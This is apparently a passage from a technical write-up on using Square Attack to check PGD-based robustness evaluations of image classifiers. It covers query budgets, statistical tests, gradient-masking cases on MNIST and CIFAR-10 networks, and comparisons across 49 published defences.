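In the Torchattacks code, the query limit applies to each restart, so the total allowed is the limit multiplied by the number of restarts. The code also resets its random seed to 0 at every call, so a second call on the same batch repeats the same random draws and adds no evidence. A fresh run requires a different seed or more restarts.

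### Where robust accuracy stops falling

A plot of robust accuracy against the number of queries can show whether the query budget was large enough. If the curve is still falling at the last query, the attack stopped too early. Dong, Fu and colleagues recommend such curves in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* because the ranking of two defences can change with the number of queries or iterations.

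Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted success against queries up to 10,000, but the plots cover three undefended ImageNet networks, on which the attack soon runs out of images to break. On ResNet-50 at $\epsilon=0.05$, the attack averaged 73 queries, so at most 7.3% of the images can have taken 1,000 or more.

The search is much slower when adversarial examples are harder to find. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the attack with a limit of 4/255, about a third of the original 0.05.

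| Undefended network | Average queries at 0.05 | Average queries at 4/255 | Failures at 0.05 | Failures at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN | 31 | 424 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 652 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Inception v3 | 197 | 1,013 | 0.3% | 5.4% |

The average query counts rose by factors of five to fourteen. At the tighter limit, half of the successful attacks on Inception v3 took at least 391 queries, so a budget of a few hundred would miss many vulnerable images even on an undefended network.

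For robust networks, results at different budgets show roughly how robust accuracy falls as the number of queries grows. On the two robust MNIST networks, AutoAttack's single run of 5,000 queries left robust accuracy at 88.56% and 92.97%. Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, with up to 200 times as many queries, left it at 88.25% and 92.58%. The extra queries lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points, so on these networks it had almost stopped falling by 5,000 queries.

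By contrast, Croce and Hein found that a longer attack greatly lowered robust accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network with k-winners-take-all activations, which keep only the largest values in each layer and make the network's output discontinuous. Robust accuracy was 20.44% after one run of 5,000 queries and 8.0% with 10,000 queries and ten restarts. The longer attack used only 500 images, but the margin of error for that sample is about 2.4 points at 8%, far less than the drop. Because they increased queries and restarts together, it is unclear which helped more. The longer run also let AutoAttack's schedule reach its smallest squares.

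Indirect evidence suggests that, for typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the $l_\infty$ curve flattens somewhere in the low thousands of queries. The advantage of Yatsura and colleagues' learned schedule had almost disappeared by 5,000 queries. If many of the remaining images had been easy to break, a better schedule would probably have broken more of them.

The $l_2$ attack needs more queries than the $l_\infty$ attack, and the learned schedule kept its advantage in the $l_2$ case even at 5,000 queries. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the median successful $l_2$ attack took 742 queries at $\epsilon=2$, compared with 52 for the $l_\infty$ attack at $\epsilon=0.3$. A 700-query $l_2$ run would have missed at least half of the images that the full run broke.

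A flat curve shows that one search method has stopped finding adversarial examples, but the accuracy at that point may be well above the true robust accuracy. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 53.10% under AutoAttack's Square Attack and 44.04% under all four AutoAttack attacks together. The choice of black-box attack can matter even more than the query budget. Dong and colleagues ran three score-based attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Accuracy was 65.5% under NES and 61.1% under SPSA, which both estimate gradients. It was 48.6% under NAttack, which learns a distribution of promising perturbations, almost the same as the 48.3% under an iterative gradient attack.

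An evaluator can start with 5,000 queries and check when the attack succeeded. If it was still breaking images in the last thousand queries, the evaluator needs to run it again with a larger budget. If it broke none, a sensible second test is 20,000 queries with several restarts on a few hundred of the surviving images, especially when the network contains discontinuous components.

### The cost compared with PGD

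Each PGD step takes a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so a 20-step run takes 40 passes. AutoAttack's 100 iterations of APGD-CE (a version of PGD that sets its own step size) take 200. A full Square Attack run makes 5,000 queries, each a single forward pass, so it takes 25 times as many passes as APGD-CE.

In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured how much computation each attack in AutoAttack uses and what it contributes. They ran the four attacks in order on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with each attack passing on only the images it failed to break. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained on adversarial examples, APGD-CE used 196 passes per image. Square Attack added 3,393 per image and took 16 times as long as APGD-CE. It broke none of the 678 images it received, so it used its full 5,000 queries on each.

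The results were similar on two other robust networks. Melis and colleagues concluded that Square Attack is not worth running on networks that do not obfuscate their gradients. On a fourth network, whose defence relies on obfuscated gradients, Square Attack raised the share of misclassified images from 75.6% to 86.5% after three gradient-based attacks had run.

The advice to leave out Square Attack is reasonable for networks whose gradients are known to be informative. But an evaluator usually runs the check on a new defence to find out whether it masks gradients, and leaving out Square Attack would assume that it doesn't.

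A heavy PGD evaluation also takes a lot of computation. Croce and Hein mention that Qin and colleagues used 200 iterations and 180 restarts in one evaluation. That is up to 72,000 passes per image, or more than fourteen Square Attack runs of 5,000 queries. An evaluator planning to run PGD this heavily could replace a few restarts with a different kind of attack.

Sampling can also greatly reduce the number of queries the check needs. On Melis and colleagues' fourth network, Square Attack broke 109 (45%) of the 244 images that the other attacks had failed to break. If an evaluator had run it on six of those 244 images, chosen at random, the chance of breaking at least one would have been about 97%, and the six runs would have taken at most 30,000 queries.

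### What one broken image proves

Suppose PGD fails to break an image and Square Attack then breaks it within the same perturbation limit. This proves that PGD missed an adversarial example, and no statistical test can make the proof stronger or weaker. The evaluator only has to confirm that the network classified the original correctly, that the altered image respects the limit, and that the network gives the same wrong answer when it sees the altered image again. (A network with random outputs may not, and needs repeated trials.)

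One such image is almost no evidence of how large the error is. In one of Melis and colleagues' four configurations, Square Attack broke a single extra image on XCiT-L12, a vision transformer. The three earlier attacks had certainly missed that image, but breaking it lowered the measured robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

How many survivors the evaluator should attack depends on how rare a failure the check is meant to catch. Let $q$ be the share of survivors that Square Attack can break at the chosen budget. The chance of breaking none of $n$ randomly chosen survivors is $(1-q)^n$. To have at least a 95% chance of breaking one, the evaluator needs

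$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

This gives 29 survivors if $q$ is 10%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. A small sample is therefore enough to expose a badly masked network but is likely to miss a rare failure.

The same formula shows what follows when Square Attack breaks nothing. If none of 500 survivors breaks, the 95% upper limit on $q$ is the value at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

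$$(1-q)^{500}=0.05,\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/500}\approx0.6\%.$$

The limit is approximately three divided by the number of survivors. For the 678 survivors on the WideResNet, that is 0.44%. Since they made up 67.8% of the images, a Square Attack with the same settings would probably lower robust accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points on similar images.

The limit covers only how many survivors Square Attack can break with that number of queries and restarts, not how many have adversarial examples. If the attack is useless against a particular network, attacking more images will push the limit towards zero even though the true share of vulnerable images stays the same.

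### Sampling error in robust accuracy

To measure how far a PGD figure overstates robustness, the evaluator needs a sample large enough to estimate a percentage. If an attack leaves a robust accuracy of $R$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

At $R=0.5$ and $n=1{,}000$, the margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/1{,}000}$, or 3.1 percentage points. With ten times as many images it falls to 1.0 point, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The last column below gives the zero-success limit when all the images are survivors.

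| Number of images | Margin at 50% robust accuracy | Upper limit on $q$ if none breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 3.0% |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.03% |

The margin of error describes how well the sample represents other images from the same source. If an evaluator attacks all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, the result has no sampling error for that test set, but it is still uncertain by about one percentage point for new photographs of the same kind.

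Repeating an attack with different random seeds measures the variation due to the attack's randomness, not the variation due to the choice of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack ten times, without restarts, on 1,000 images from MNIST. Robust accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' network averaged 87.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Their much stronger attack with 50 restarts left 88.25% on all 10,000 images. The weaker attack's lower figure probably arose because the 1,000 images were slightly easier to break than the full set. The margin of error for 1,000 images is about two points here, which is enough to explain the difference. The standard deviation between seeds doesn't include this error, because all ten runs used the same images.

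### Comparing the attacks on the same images

If PGD runs on one sample of images and Square Attack on another, the comparison between them includes the sampling error from both samples. Using the same images for both attacks cancels most of this error, because an image that one attack breaks easily tends to be easy for the other.

Suppose, with invented figures, that PGD leaves 520 of 1,000 images correctly classified and Square Attack leaves 500. If the two attacks had used separate samples, the difference of two points would have a margin of 4.4 points and could easily be due to chance. But suppose they used the same images, with these results:

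| | Square Attack failed | Square Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PGD failed | 485 | 35 |
| PGD succeeded | 15 | 465 |

(The 465 include images that the network misclassified before any attack.)

McNemar's test uses only the images on which the attacks disagree. If neither attack were better overall, each of those 50 images would be equally likely to fall to either one. Let $s$ be the number that only Square Attack broke and $g$ the number that only PGD broke. The test statistic is

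$$\chi^2=\frac{(s-g)^2}{s+g}=\frac{(35-15)^2}{50}=8.0.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 8.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.005. The 95% margin for the difference is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{s+g-\frac{(s-g)^2}{n}}\approx1.4\text{ points},$$

so Square Attack's advantage on similar images is probably between 0.6 and 3.4 points. Only 485 images survived both attacks, which lowers the upper bound for this sample to 48.5%.

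PGD can miss images that Square Attack breaks even when the test is non-significant. If each attack broke 25 images that the other missed, $\chi^2$ would be zero, but PGD would still have failed on 25 images.

Published papers seldom give all four counts, but it is sometimes possible to put limits on them. Croce and Hein tested a defence based on feature scattering on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. APGD-CE left 6,442 correctly classified, Square Attack left 5,912, and only 3,664 survived all four attacks in AutoAttack. At least 3,664 images therefore survived both APGD-CE and Square Attack, so Square Attack can have broken at most $6{,}442-3{,}664=2{,}778$ images that APGD-CE missed. The reverse number is at most $5{,}912-3{,}664=2{,}248$. With at most 5,026 disagreements and a difference of 530,

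$$\chi^2\ge\frac{530^2}{5{,}026}\approx56.$$

The difference is therefore far too large to be due to chance, even in the case least favourable to Square Attack.

### All images or survivors only

AutoAttack runs Square Attack last and only on images that its other attacks failed to break. This lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy with the least computation, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy under Square Attack alone, so the evaluator can't compare Square Attack directly with PGD. Accuracy can only stay the same or fall with each added attack, so a drop at the last step doesn't mean that Square Attack is the stronger attack.

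Which attack the images survived also matters. Melis and colleagues ran Square Attack only on the images that three gradient-based attacks had failed to break. If Square Attack breaks none of those images, we learn little about an ordinary PGD run, which may have missed images that the targeted attacks among the three caught. To check a published PGD figure, the evaluator should use the images that survived that PGD run.

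Running Square Attack on all images shows every image on which it and PGD agree or disagree. It also shows whether Square Attack works on this network at all. If it breaks hardly any of the images that PGD broke easily, its failure on the images that PGD did not break is weak evidence of robustness.

Square Attack can break many ordinary images but few of those that survive another attack. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, it broke 3,404 images on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Targeted APGD-DLR, the strongest single attack on that network, left 4,428 images unbroken, and Square Attack broke at most 24 of them.

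Running Square Attack only on the survivors of another attack often saves fewer queries than it seems to. On the same network, Square Attack failed on 5,310 images when run on the full test set, and those images took 26.6 million queries at 5,000 each. Running it only on the survivors of targeted APGD-DLR would have taken about 22.1 million. The full run also used queries on the images it broke, but such images usually break well before the limit. For a network like this one, running Square Attack on every image takes perhaps a quarter more queries and gives a much more useful result.

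If even that takes too many queries, the evaluator can run Square Attack on a random sample of the images that survived PGD and a smaller sample of those that PGD broke. If Square Attack breaks a survivor, PGD missed an adversarial example for that image. Square Attack's success rate on the images that PGD broke shows how often it finds adversarial examples when they are known to exist.

### What a report should state

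Readers need enough detail to repeat the check and to judge what a failure to find anything is worth. A report should give:

- the norm, the value of $\epsilon$ and any preprocessing, which must be the same for both attacks;
- the number of images, how the evaluator chose them, and how many the network classified correctly before any attack;
- whether Square Attack ran on all images or on survivors, and which attack they had survived;
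- the number of queries per run, restarts and forward passes per candidate;
- the starting size of the squares, whether the schedule matched the budget, the software version and the random seed;
- the loss, number of steps, step size and restarts for PGD;
- the number of images that both attacks broke, that only PGD broke, that only Square Attack broke, and that neither broke.

An attack's name doesn't establish which methods were run or on how many images. HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack*, a tutorial for a robustness-testing library, builds an "AutoAttack" from ten PGD configurations without Square Attack, runs it on five images, and reports a robust accuracy of 0%. The tiny sample saves time, which is fine for a demonstration. If used as an evaluation, the test would include no check that is independent of gradients, and its result would be compatible with a robust accuracy of up to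 45% on similar images.

In *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) ran Square Attack with 5,000 queries on the CIFAR-10 test set. They wrote that accuracy was lower under this attack than under white-box attacks such as PGD, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. Lower accuracy would instead suggest gradient masking, but their tables show higher accuracy under Square Attack: for one ordinary adversarially trained network, it was 55.12%, compared with 51.9% under 100-step PGD. These figures give no sign of masking, but without results for each image, readers cannot tell how many images only Square Attack broke.

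## Experiments on models where PGD was known to struggle

Before Square Attack was published, researchers had found networks on which an ordinary PGD run greatly overestimated robust accuracy, or on which PGD needed many restarts. These networks are a good test of Square Attack as a check on PGD, because an evaluator knows in advance that the check should produce a warning. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on six such networks, four trained on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10.

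### An MNIST network under a different norm

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against $l_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, and it withstands most of them. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reported that the same network is highly susceptible to $l_2$ changes, and called this overfitting to the $l_\infty$ norm. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, thought this criticism somewhat unfair, since the network resists the kind of change it was trained to resist. PGD misses most of the network's weakness to $l_2$ changes, which is the important point for a robustness check.

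Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the network at three $l_2$ limits. They ran PGD from 1, 10 and 100 random starts, and gave Square Attack and three other score-based attacks 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the network's robust accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | $\epsilon=2.0$ | $\epsilon=2.5$ | $\epsilon=3.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
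| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At $\epsilon=2.5$, one run of Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 2.4%, while 100 PGD runs had reduced it only to 36.0%. Robust accuracy under PGD was still falling steeply between 10 and 100 starts, so a careful evaluator could have seen without a black-box attack that PGD was overestimating robustness, but not by how much. Random variation does not explain this gap. Over ten random seeds at $\epsilon=2$, on 1,000 images, robust accuracy under Square Attack averaged 16.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

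Tramèr and Boneh had found a similar gap on their own copy of the network a year earlier. At $\epsilon=2$, PGD left 78.1% of 1,000 images correctly classified, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, left 14.0%. The share of images that withstood every $l_2$ attack they tried was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network, so the $l_\infty$ training had given almost no protection at this limit. The gradient attacks did break 27 images that the Boundary Attack missed.

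### How the first layer hides the gradient

Tramèr and Boneh trace the failure to the network's first layer. Nearly all of its filters have very small weights, but three have a single large weight each, so each of these responds to one pixel at a time. With $x$ for the pixel's brightness and $\alpha$ for a positive constant, the filter computes either

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x-0.3))\quad\text{or}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x-0.7)),$$

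where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is zero until the pixel is brighter than the threshold, and below the threshold the derivative is zero too.

Most MNIST pixels are pure black (0) or pure white (1). An $l_\infty$ attack with $\epsilon=0.3$ can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white pixel to no less than 0.7, so almost no filter switches on or off. The loss surface is then rather flat but smooth, and PGD performs well on it.

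An $l_2$ attack can change a few pixels by much more. Raising $k$ black pixels to 0.3 gives a perturbation with an $l_2$ norm of $0.3\sqrt k$, so $\epsilon=2$ allows 44 of the 784 pixels to reach the threshold. Crossing it can have a large effect, but nearly all these filters start switched off, so the gradient at the original image doesn't indicate which pixels to choose. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss in the plane containing PGD's perturbation and one from a gradient-free attack. In their two examples, the loss rose in sharp steps, and the gradient-free attack succeeded in a direction perpendicular to PGD's.

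Tramèr and Boneh attribute to Li and colleagues the earlier explanation that adversarial training makes the gradients very small. Tramèr and Boneh object that this cannot explain why PGD works so well on the same network under the $l_\infty$ norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) further supports the threshold explanation. It compared MNIST networks trained in several ways and found that having thresholding filters correlated strongly with weakness to decision-based $l_1$ and $l_2$ attacks. A training method that produced fewer of these filters gave a network that resisted the attacks better. This is a correlation across a handful of networks, but it is consistent with what the filters compute.

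The thresholds may also explain why Square Attack succeeds. Its $l_2$ version concentrates large changes on a few neighbouring pixels, which pushes some of them across a threshold. The attack then uses the margin to check whether the changes helped.

This type of masking depends on the norm. Under $l_\infty$ at 0.3, Tramèr and Boneh's copy of the network had 91.1% robust accuracy under PGD and 98.5% under a newer version of the Boundary Attack. PGD was the stronger attack, as expected when gradients are informative. An evaluator who ran the check only under $l_\infty$ would have seen no sign of the $l_2$ problem.

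### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training methods that act on a network's logits. Clean logit pairing (CLP) penalises differences between the logits of two ordinary training images, and logit squeezing (LSQ) penalises large logits. Neither needs adversarial examples during training, so both require much less computation than adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues reported that CLP was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

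*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) showed that both defences appeared robust because they had been tested with weak attacks. Kannan and colleagues had not released their CLP and LSQ networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own from the published description. They plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima, where PGD can stop before it reaches an adversarial example.

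Restarts help on such a surface, but sometimes only a few of them succeed. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 starting points on single MNIST images and recorded the final loss each time. A cross-entropy above $-\ln 0.1\approx2.3$ guarantees misclassification, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the nine others must have a higher one. For some images, very few starting points led to a loss that high.

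The next table combines their results on 1,000 images with results Andriushchenko and colleagues later obtained on the same networks. The perturbation limit is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | CLP, MNIST | LSQ, MNIST | CLP, CIFAR-10 | LSQ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, default settings, 1 start | 62.4% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 27.0% |
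| PGD, tuned, 1 start | 29.1% | 39.0% | 0.4% | 7.0% |
| PGD, tuned, many starts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| SPSA | 44.8% | 54.1% | 0.3% | 13.6% |
| Bandits | 33.3% | 37.3% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| SignHunter | 62.1% | 65.7% | 0.1% | 13.2% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 7.2% |

PGD with 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10 beat Square Attack on three of the four networks. The exception was LSQ on MNIST, where Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.6% and PGD to 5.0%. On LSQ for CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy to 1.7% and Square Attack to 7.2%, so an evaluator who relied on Square Attack alone would have overestimated this network's robustness.

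Square Attack comes close to the results of PGD with many starts while using much less computation. PGD with 10,000 starts of 200 steps takes 4 million passes on an MNIST image it never breaks, counting forward and backward passes separately. That is 200 times Square Attack's limit of 20,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, where PGD used 100 starts of 400 steps, it takes only four times as many passes as Square Attack's limit.

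Andriushchenko and colleagues' table compares Square Attack with the first and third rows for PGD but leaves out the second, a single tuned run. That run helps separate the effect of tuning from the effect of restarts, because the default and restarted attacks also differ in step size and number of steps. On MNIST, the default attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, while the tuned one takes 200 steps of about 0.2, or two-thirds of the perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10, one tuned PGD run did about as well as Square Attack on both networks (0.4% against 0.2%, and 7.0% against 7.2%), so the warning there mostly reflects poor PGD settings, which a search over step sizes would have fixed. On MNIST, a single tuned run still left accuracy at 29.1% and 39.0%, so the distorted loss surface remained a serious obstacle.

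Such large steps probably did not work by chance. Croce and Hein noticed that, on other defences, PGD sometimes does best with an extreme step size of $2\epsilon$. They suggest that these defences make the loss surface unsuitable for gradient-based search, and that PGD with steps of that size is closer to an informed random search.

Mosbach and colleagues also ran the same series of attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST network. Its robust accuracy fell from 95.2% under default PGD to 88.0% with 10,000 starts, while that of LSQ fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. Because stronger attacks lower robust accuracy for almost any network, the two differ in the size of the fall.

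### Black-box attacks that missed the problem

The other black-box attacks in these tables also use only the network's scores, and several of them would have let the PGD figures pass.

Bandits estimates a gradient from differences between scores, and treats nearby pixels alike to save queries. SignHunter changes every pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, flips the signs in whole blocks of a coarse grid, keeps the flips that help, and then refines the grid. Square Attack left a lower robust accuracy than one default PGD run in all seven tests (three $l_2$ limits and four logit-pairing networks). Bandits and SignHunter each did so in four, though in one of SignHunter's four the difference was 0.3 points. SimBA, which Andriushchenko and colleagues ran only in the $l_2$ tests, did so in none.

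At $\epsilon=2$ under the $l_2$ norm, PGD left one network with 79.6% robust accuracy, while Square Attack left it with 16.7%. All three rival attacks would have seemed to confirm the PGD figure, even though Andriushchenko and colleagues searched for good settings for both Bandits and SimBA in this test.

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that SignHunter fails under $l_2$ because it considers only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, $\epsilon/\sqrt d$. On an MNIST image with 784 pixels and $\epsilon=2$, that amount is $2/28\approx0.07$. Even at $\epsilon=3$ it is 0.11, far below the 0.3 that a black pixel needs to reach the first threshold. SignHunter therefore never tries the kind of change the network is vulnerable to, however many queries it is allowed.

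A gradient estimated from scores can mislead an attack much as an exact one can. On the MNIST logit-pairing networks, SPSA left accuracies of 44.8% and 54.1%, higher than a single tuned PGD run did, even though its 200 steps with 8,192 samples each take at least 1.6 million queries on an image that survives. Bandits did better than SPSA on those two networks but worse on the two CIFAR-10 networks, where it left a higher accuracy than even default PGD.

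SignHunter reduced the robust accuracy of CLP on CIFAR-10 to 0.1%, the lowest of any black-box attack, but was nearly useless against CLP on MNIST. A report that "a black-box attack" did worse than PGD is therefore uninformative unless it names the attack and gives some evidence that the attack works on the network in question.

### Two robust MNIST networks

The remaining two cases were Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, under the $l_\infty$ threat model it was trained for, and a network trained with TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' variant of adversarial training. PGD had not failed badly on either, and both were standard targets for new attacks. Mądry and colleagues had run a public contest, the *mnist challenge*, to find the best attack on their network. Entrants had no limit on computation, and most used the network's gradients.

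| Network | Best earlier result | SignHunter | Square Attack, up to 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.13% | 91.47% | 88.25% |
| TRADES | 93.33% | not reported | 92.58% |

On the first network, Square Attack came within 0.12 percentage points of the record for lowest robust accuracy, a difference of about 12 of the 10,000 test images. On the second, it set a new record, 0.75 points below the best white-box result. Later attacks lowered the second network's robust accuracy only slightly further, to 92.46% by August 2021.

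These records took a lot of computation, so they do not show what an ordinary evaluation would have found. Croce and Hein ran PGD on both networks with 100 steps and five starts, using three step sizes, with and without momentum. The best of these six versions left accuracy at 90.29% on Mądry and colleagues' network and 93.80% on the TRADES network. A single run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries left it at 88.56% and 92.97%, so the check would have produced a warning on both. Croce and Hein later found that Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks in their evaluation.

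But as far as attacks have shown, both networks are robust to most changes within this limit. The differences of 1.7 points on the first and 0.8 on the second are tiny compared with the gaps of 56 to 68 points between one default PGD run and Square Attack in the $l_2$ tests and on the two MNIST logit-pairing networks. PGD also had less computation here, with 1,000 passes per surviving image against 5,000. Differences this small show that PGD missed some adversarial examples, and the most likely remedy is a longer PGD run, but they are poor evidence that the defence consists of gradient masking.

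### A network with overscaled logits

A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues has a different fault. Its logits leave PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein made PGD work again by dividing the logits by a constant. They ran 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 images, first on the original network and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000.

The gradient vanishes because of rounding. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds its nearest rival's by $g$, so the rival's probability is about $e^{-g}$. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once $g$ exceeds about 17, and the part of the gradient weighted by $p_y-1$ becomes zero. PGD can still follow the part weighted by the other classes' probabilities, because an $l_\infty$ step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. But the smallest positive number in this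 format is about $10^{-45}$, so beyond a gap of roughly 100 the rival's probability rounds to zero as well.

At a logit gap of 120, for example, the rival class's probability should be about $10^{-52}$, which the computer stores as zero. PGD then leaves the image unchanged at every step. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the gap to 12 and raises the probability to about $6\times10^{-6}$, which is large enough for PGD to work.

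Croce and Hein evaluated the network on the full test set, where it classified 81.30% of images correctly before any attack. PGD with cross-entropy and five starts reduced accuracy to the same 78.94% with all three step sizes, with and without momentum. This agreement is suspicious because changing the step size normally changes the result at least a little. With the margin in place of cross-entropy, the six versions of PGD reduced accuracy to between 40.21% and 42.30%.

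Square Attack, whose choices do not depend on the scale of the logits, reduced robust accuracy to 47.99% with 5,000 queries. This would have shown that the cross-entropy PGD figure was at least 31 points too high. Repaired PGD gave a figure almost eight points lower than Square Attack's, so the right response was to fix PGD rather than publish Square Attack's figure. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their evaluation had largely avoided the problem. Their figure was still about three points too high, but Square Attack would not have revealed this error because its own figure was higher.

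Croce and Hein's more general remedy is a loss that rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. A constant factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, however, PGD with this loss left between 44.45% and 57.45%, depending on the step size and momentum, which is worse than with the plain margin. Invariance to scale removes one cause of failure, but it doesn't make a loss the best choice for every network.

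### The choice of networks and settings

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose their six networks because PGD had difficulty with them. Results on these networks can therefore show that Square Attack detects a PGD failure when one exists, but not how common such failures are among new defences.

Four of the six models also classify MNIST digits, which are unusual images because their pixels are nearly all black or white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) converted the input pixels of an ordinary MNIST network to pure black or white and obtained $l_\infty$ robustness similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' network, with at most 11.4% error under an iterative gradient attack. Thresholding filters have much the same effect, and they work because the pixels are already close to black or white. This is not true of photographs, so the dramatic $l_2$ result may be weak evidence about masking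 in networks for colour images.

One test in the paper's supplement partly addresses both objections. Lin and colleagues had used PGD to measure the robustness of their post-averaging defence, which classifies an image by averaging the network's output over random points around it. With perturbations limited to 8/255, accuracy was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet under PGD, but only 15.8% and 0.4% under Square Attack. Both datasets consist of photographs, and the defence was a recent proposal that Andriushchenko and colleagues were testing for themselves.

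Andriushchenko and colleagues varied $p$, the share of the image covered by the attack's starting squares, from test to test. For the $l_2$ attack they used $p=0.1$, which gives a square nine pixels wide on a 28-pixel-wide MNIST digit. For the logit-pairing networks they used $p=0.3$, or 15 pixels on MNIST. For the two robust MNIST networks, the main text gives $p=0.8$, or 25 pixels, but the supplement gives $p=0.3$ for all $l_\infty$ attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their evidence that $p$ matters little comes from an undefended ImageNet network, where almost any version of the attack succeeds.

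If $p$ was chosen after the results were known, an evaluator who uses a single default value should expect slightly weaker attacks than these tables suggest. The difference is small on the two robust MNIST networks, where AutoAttack's version, which uses the same $p$ for every network, did almost as well. The $l_2$ and logit-pairing tests have no such comparison.

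## What a comparison of 49 published defences shows

A test on six hand-picked networks does not show how often Square Attack gives a warning on an ordinary defence, or how often it gives none when the gradient result is badly wrong. Croce and Hein evaluated AutoAttack on 49 networks and reported the robust accuracy under each of its four attacks separately, which gives a rough answer to both questions.

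### How the comparison worked

The 49 networks came from recent defence papers. Their designers had trained 43 of them to resist $l_\infty$ changes and six to resist $l_2$ changes. Most classify CIFAR-10, and the rest classify MNIST, ImageNet or CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). Croce and Hein used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the others from released code. They attacked the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

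Square Attack ran once, for 5,000 queries, with the same settings on every network. APGD-CE ran once, for 100 iterations. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at fixed iterations. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

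Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure but aims at one chosen wrong class $t$, by maximising

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. It runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. The fourth attack, targeted FAB, also follows gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.

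AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. For 48 of the 49 networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the gap was more than ten points. It is therefore a reasonable standard for judging the single attacks. If robust accuracy is 60% under APGD-CE and 40% under AutoAttack, the APGD-CE figure is at least 20 points too high.

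### Seven warnings on nine overstated results

The warning counts below come from subtracting one column of Croce and Hein's results from another, because they did not count warnings themselves. The counts cover the 28 CIFAR-10 networks tested at the usual $l_\infty$ limit (8/255, or the almost identical 0.031).

For nine of the 28 defences, robust accuracy was more than ten points higher under APGD-CE than under AutoAttack. Square Attack gave a warning for seven of those nine and for none of the other 19. The table lists the nine, starting with the one whose robust accuracy was most overstated.

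| Network | APGD-CE | Square Attack | Targeted APGD-DLR | AutoAttack | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
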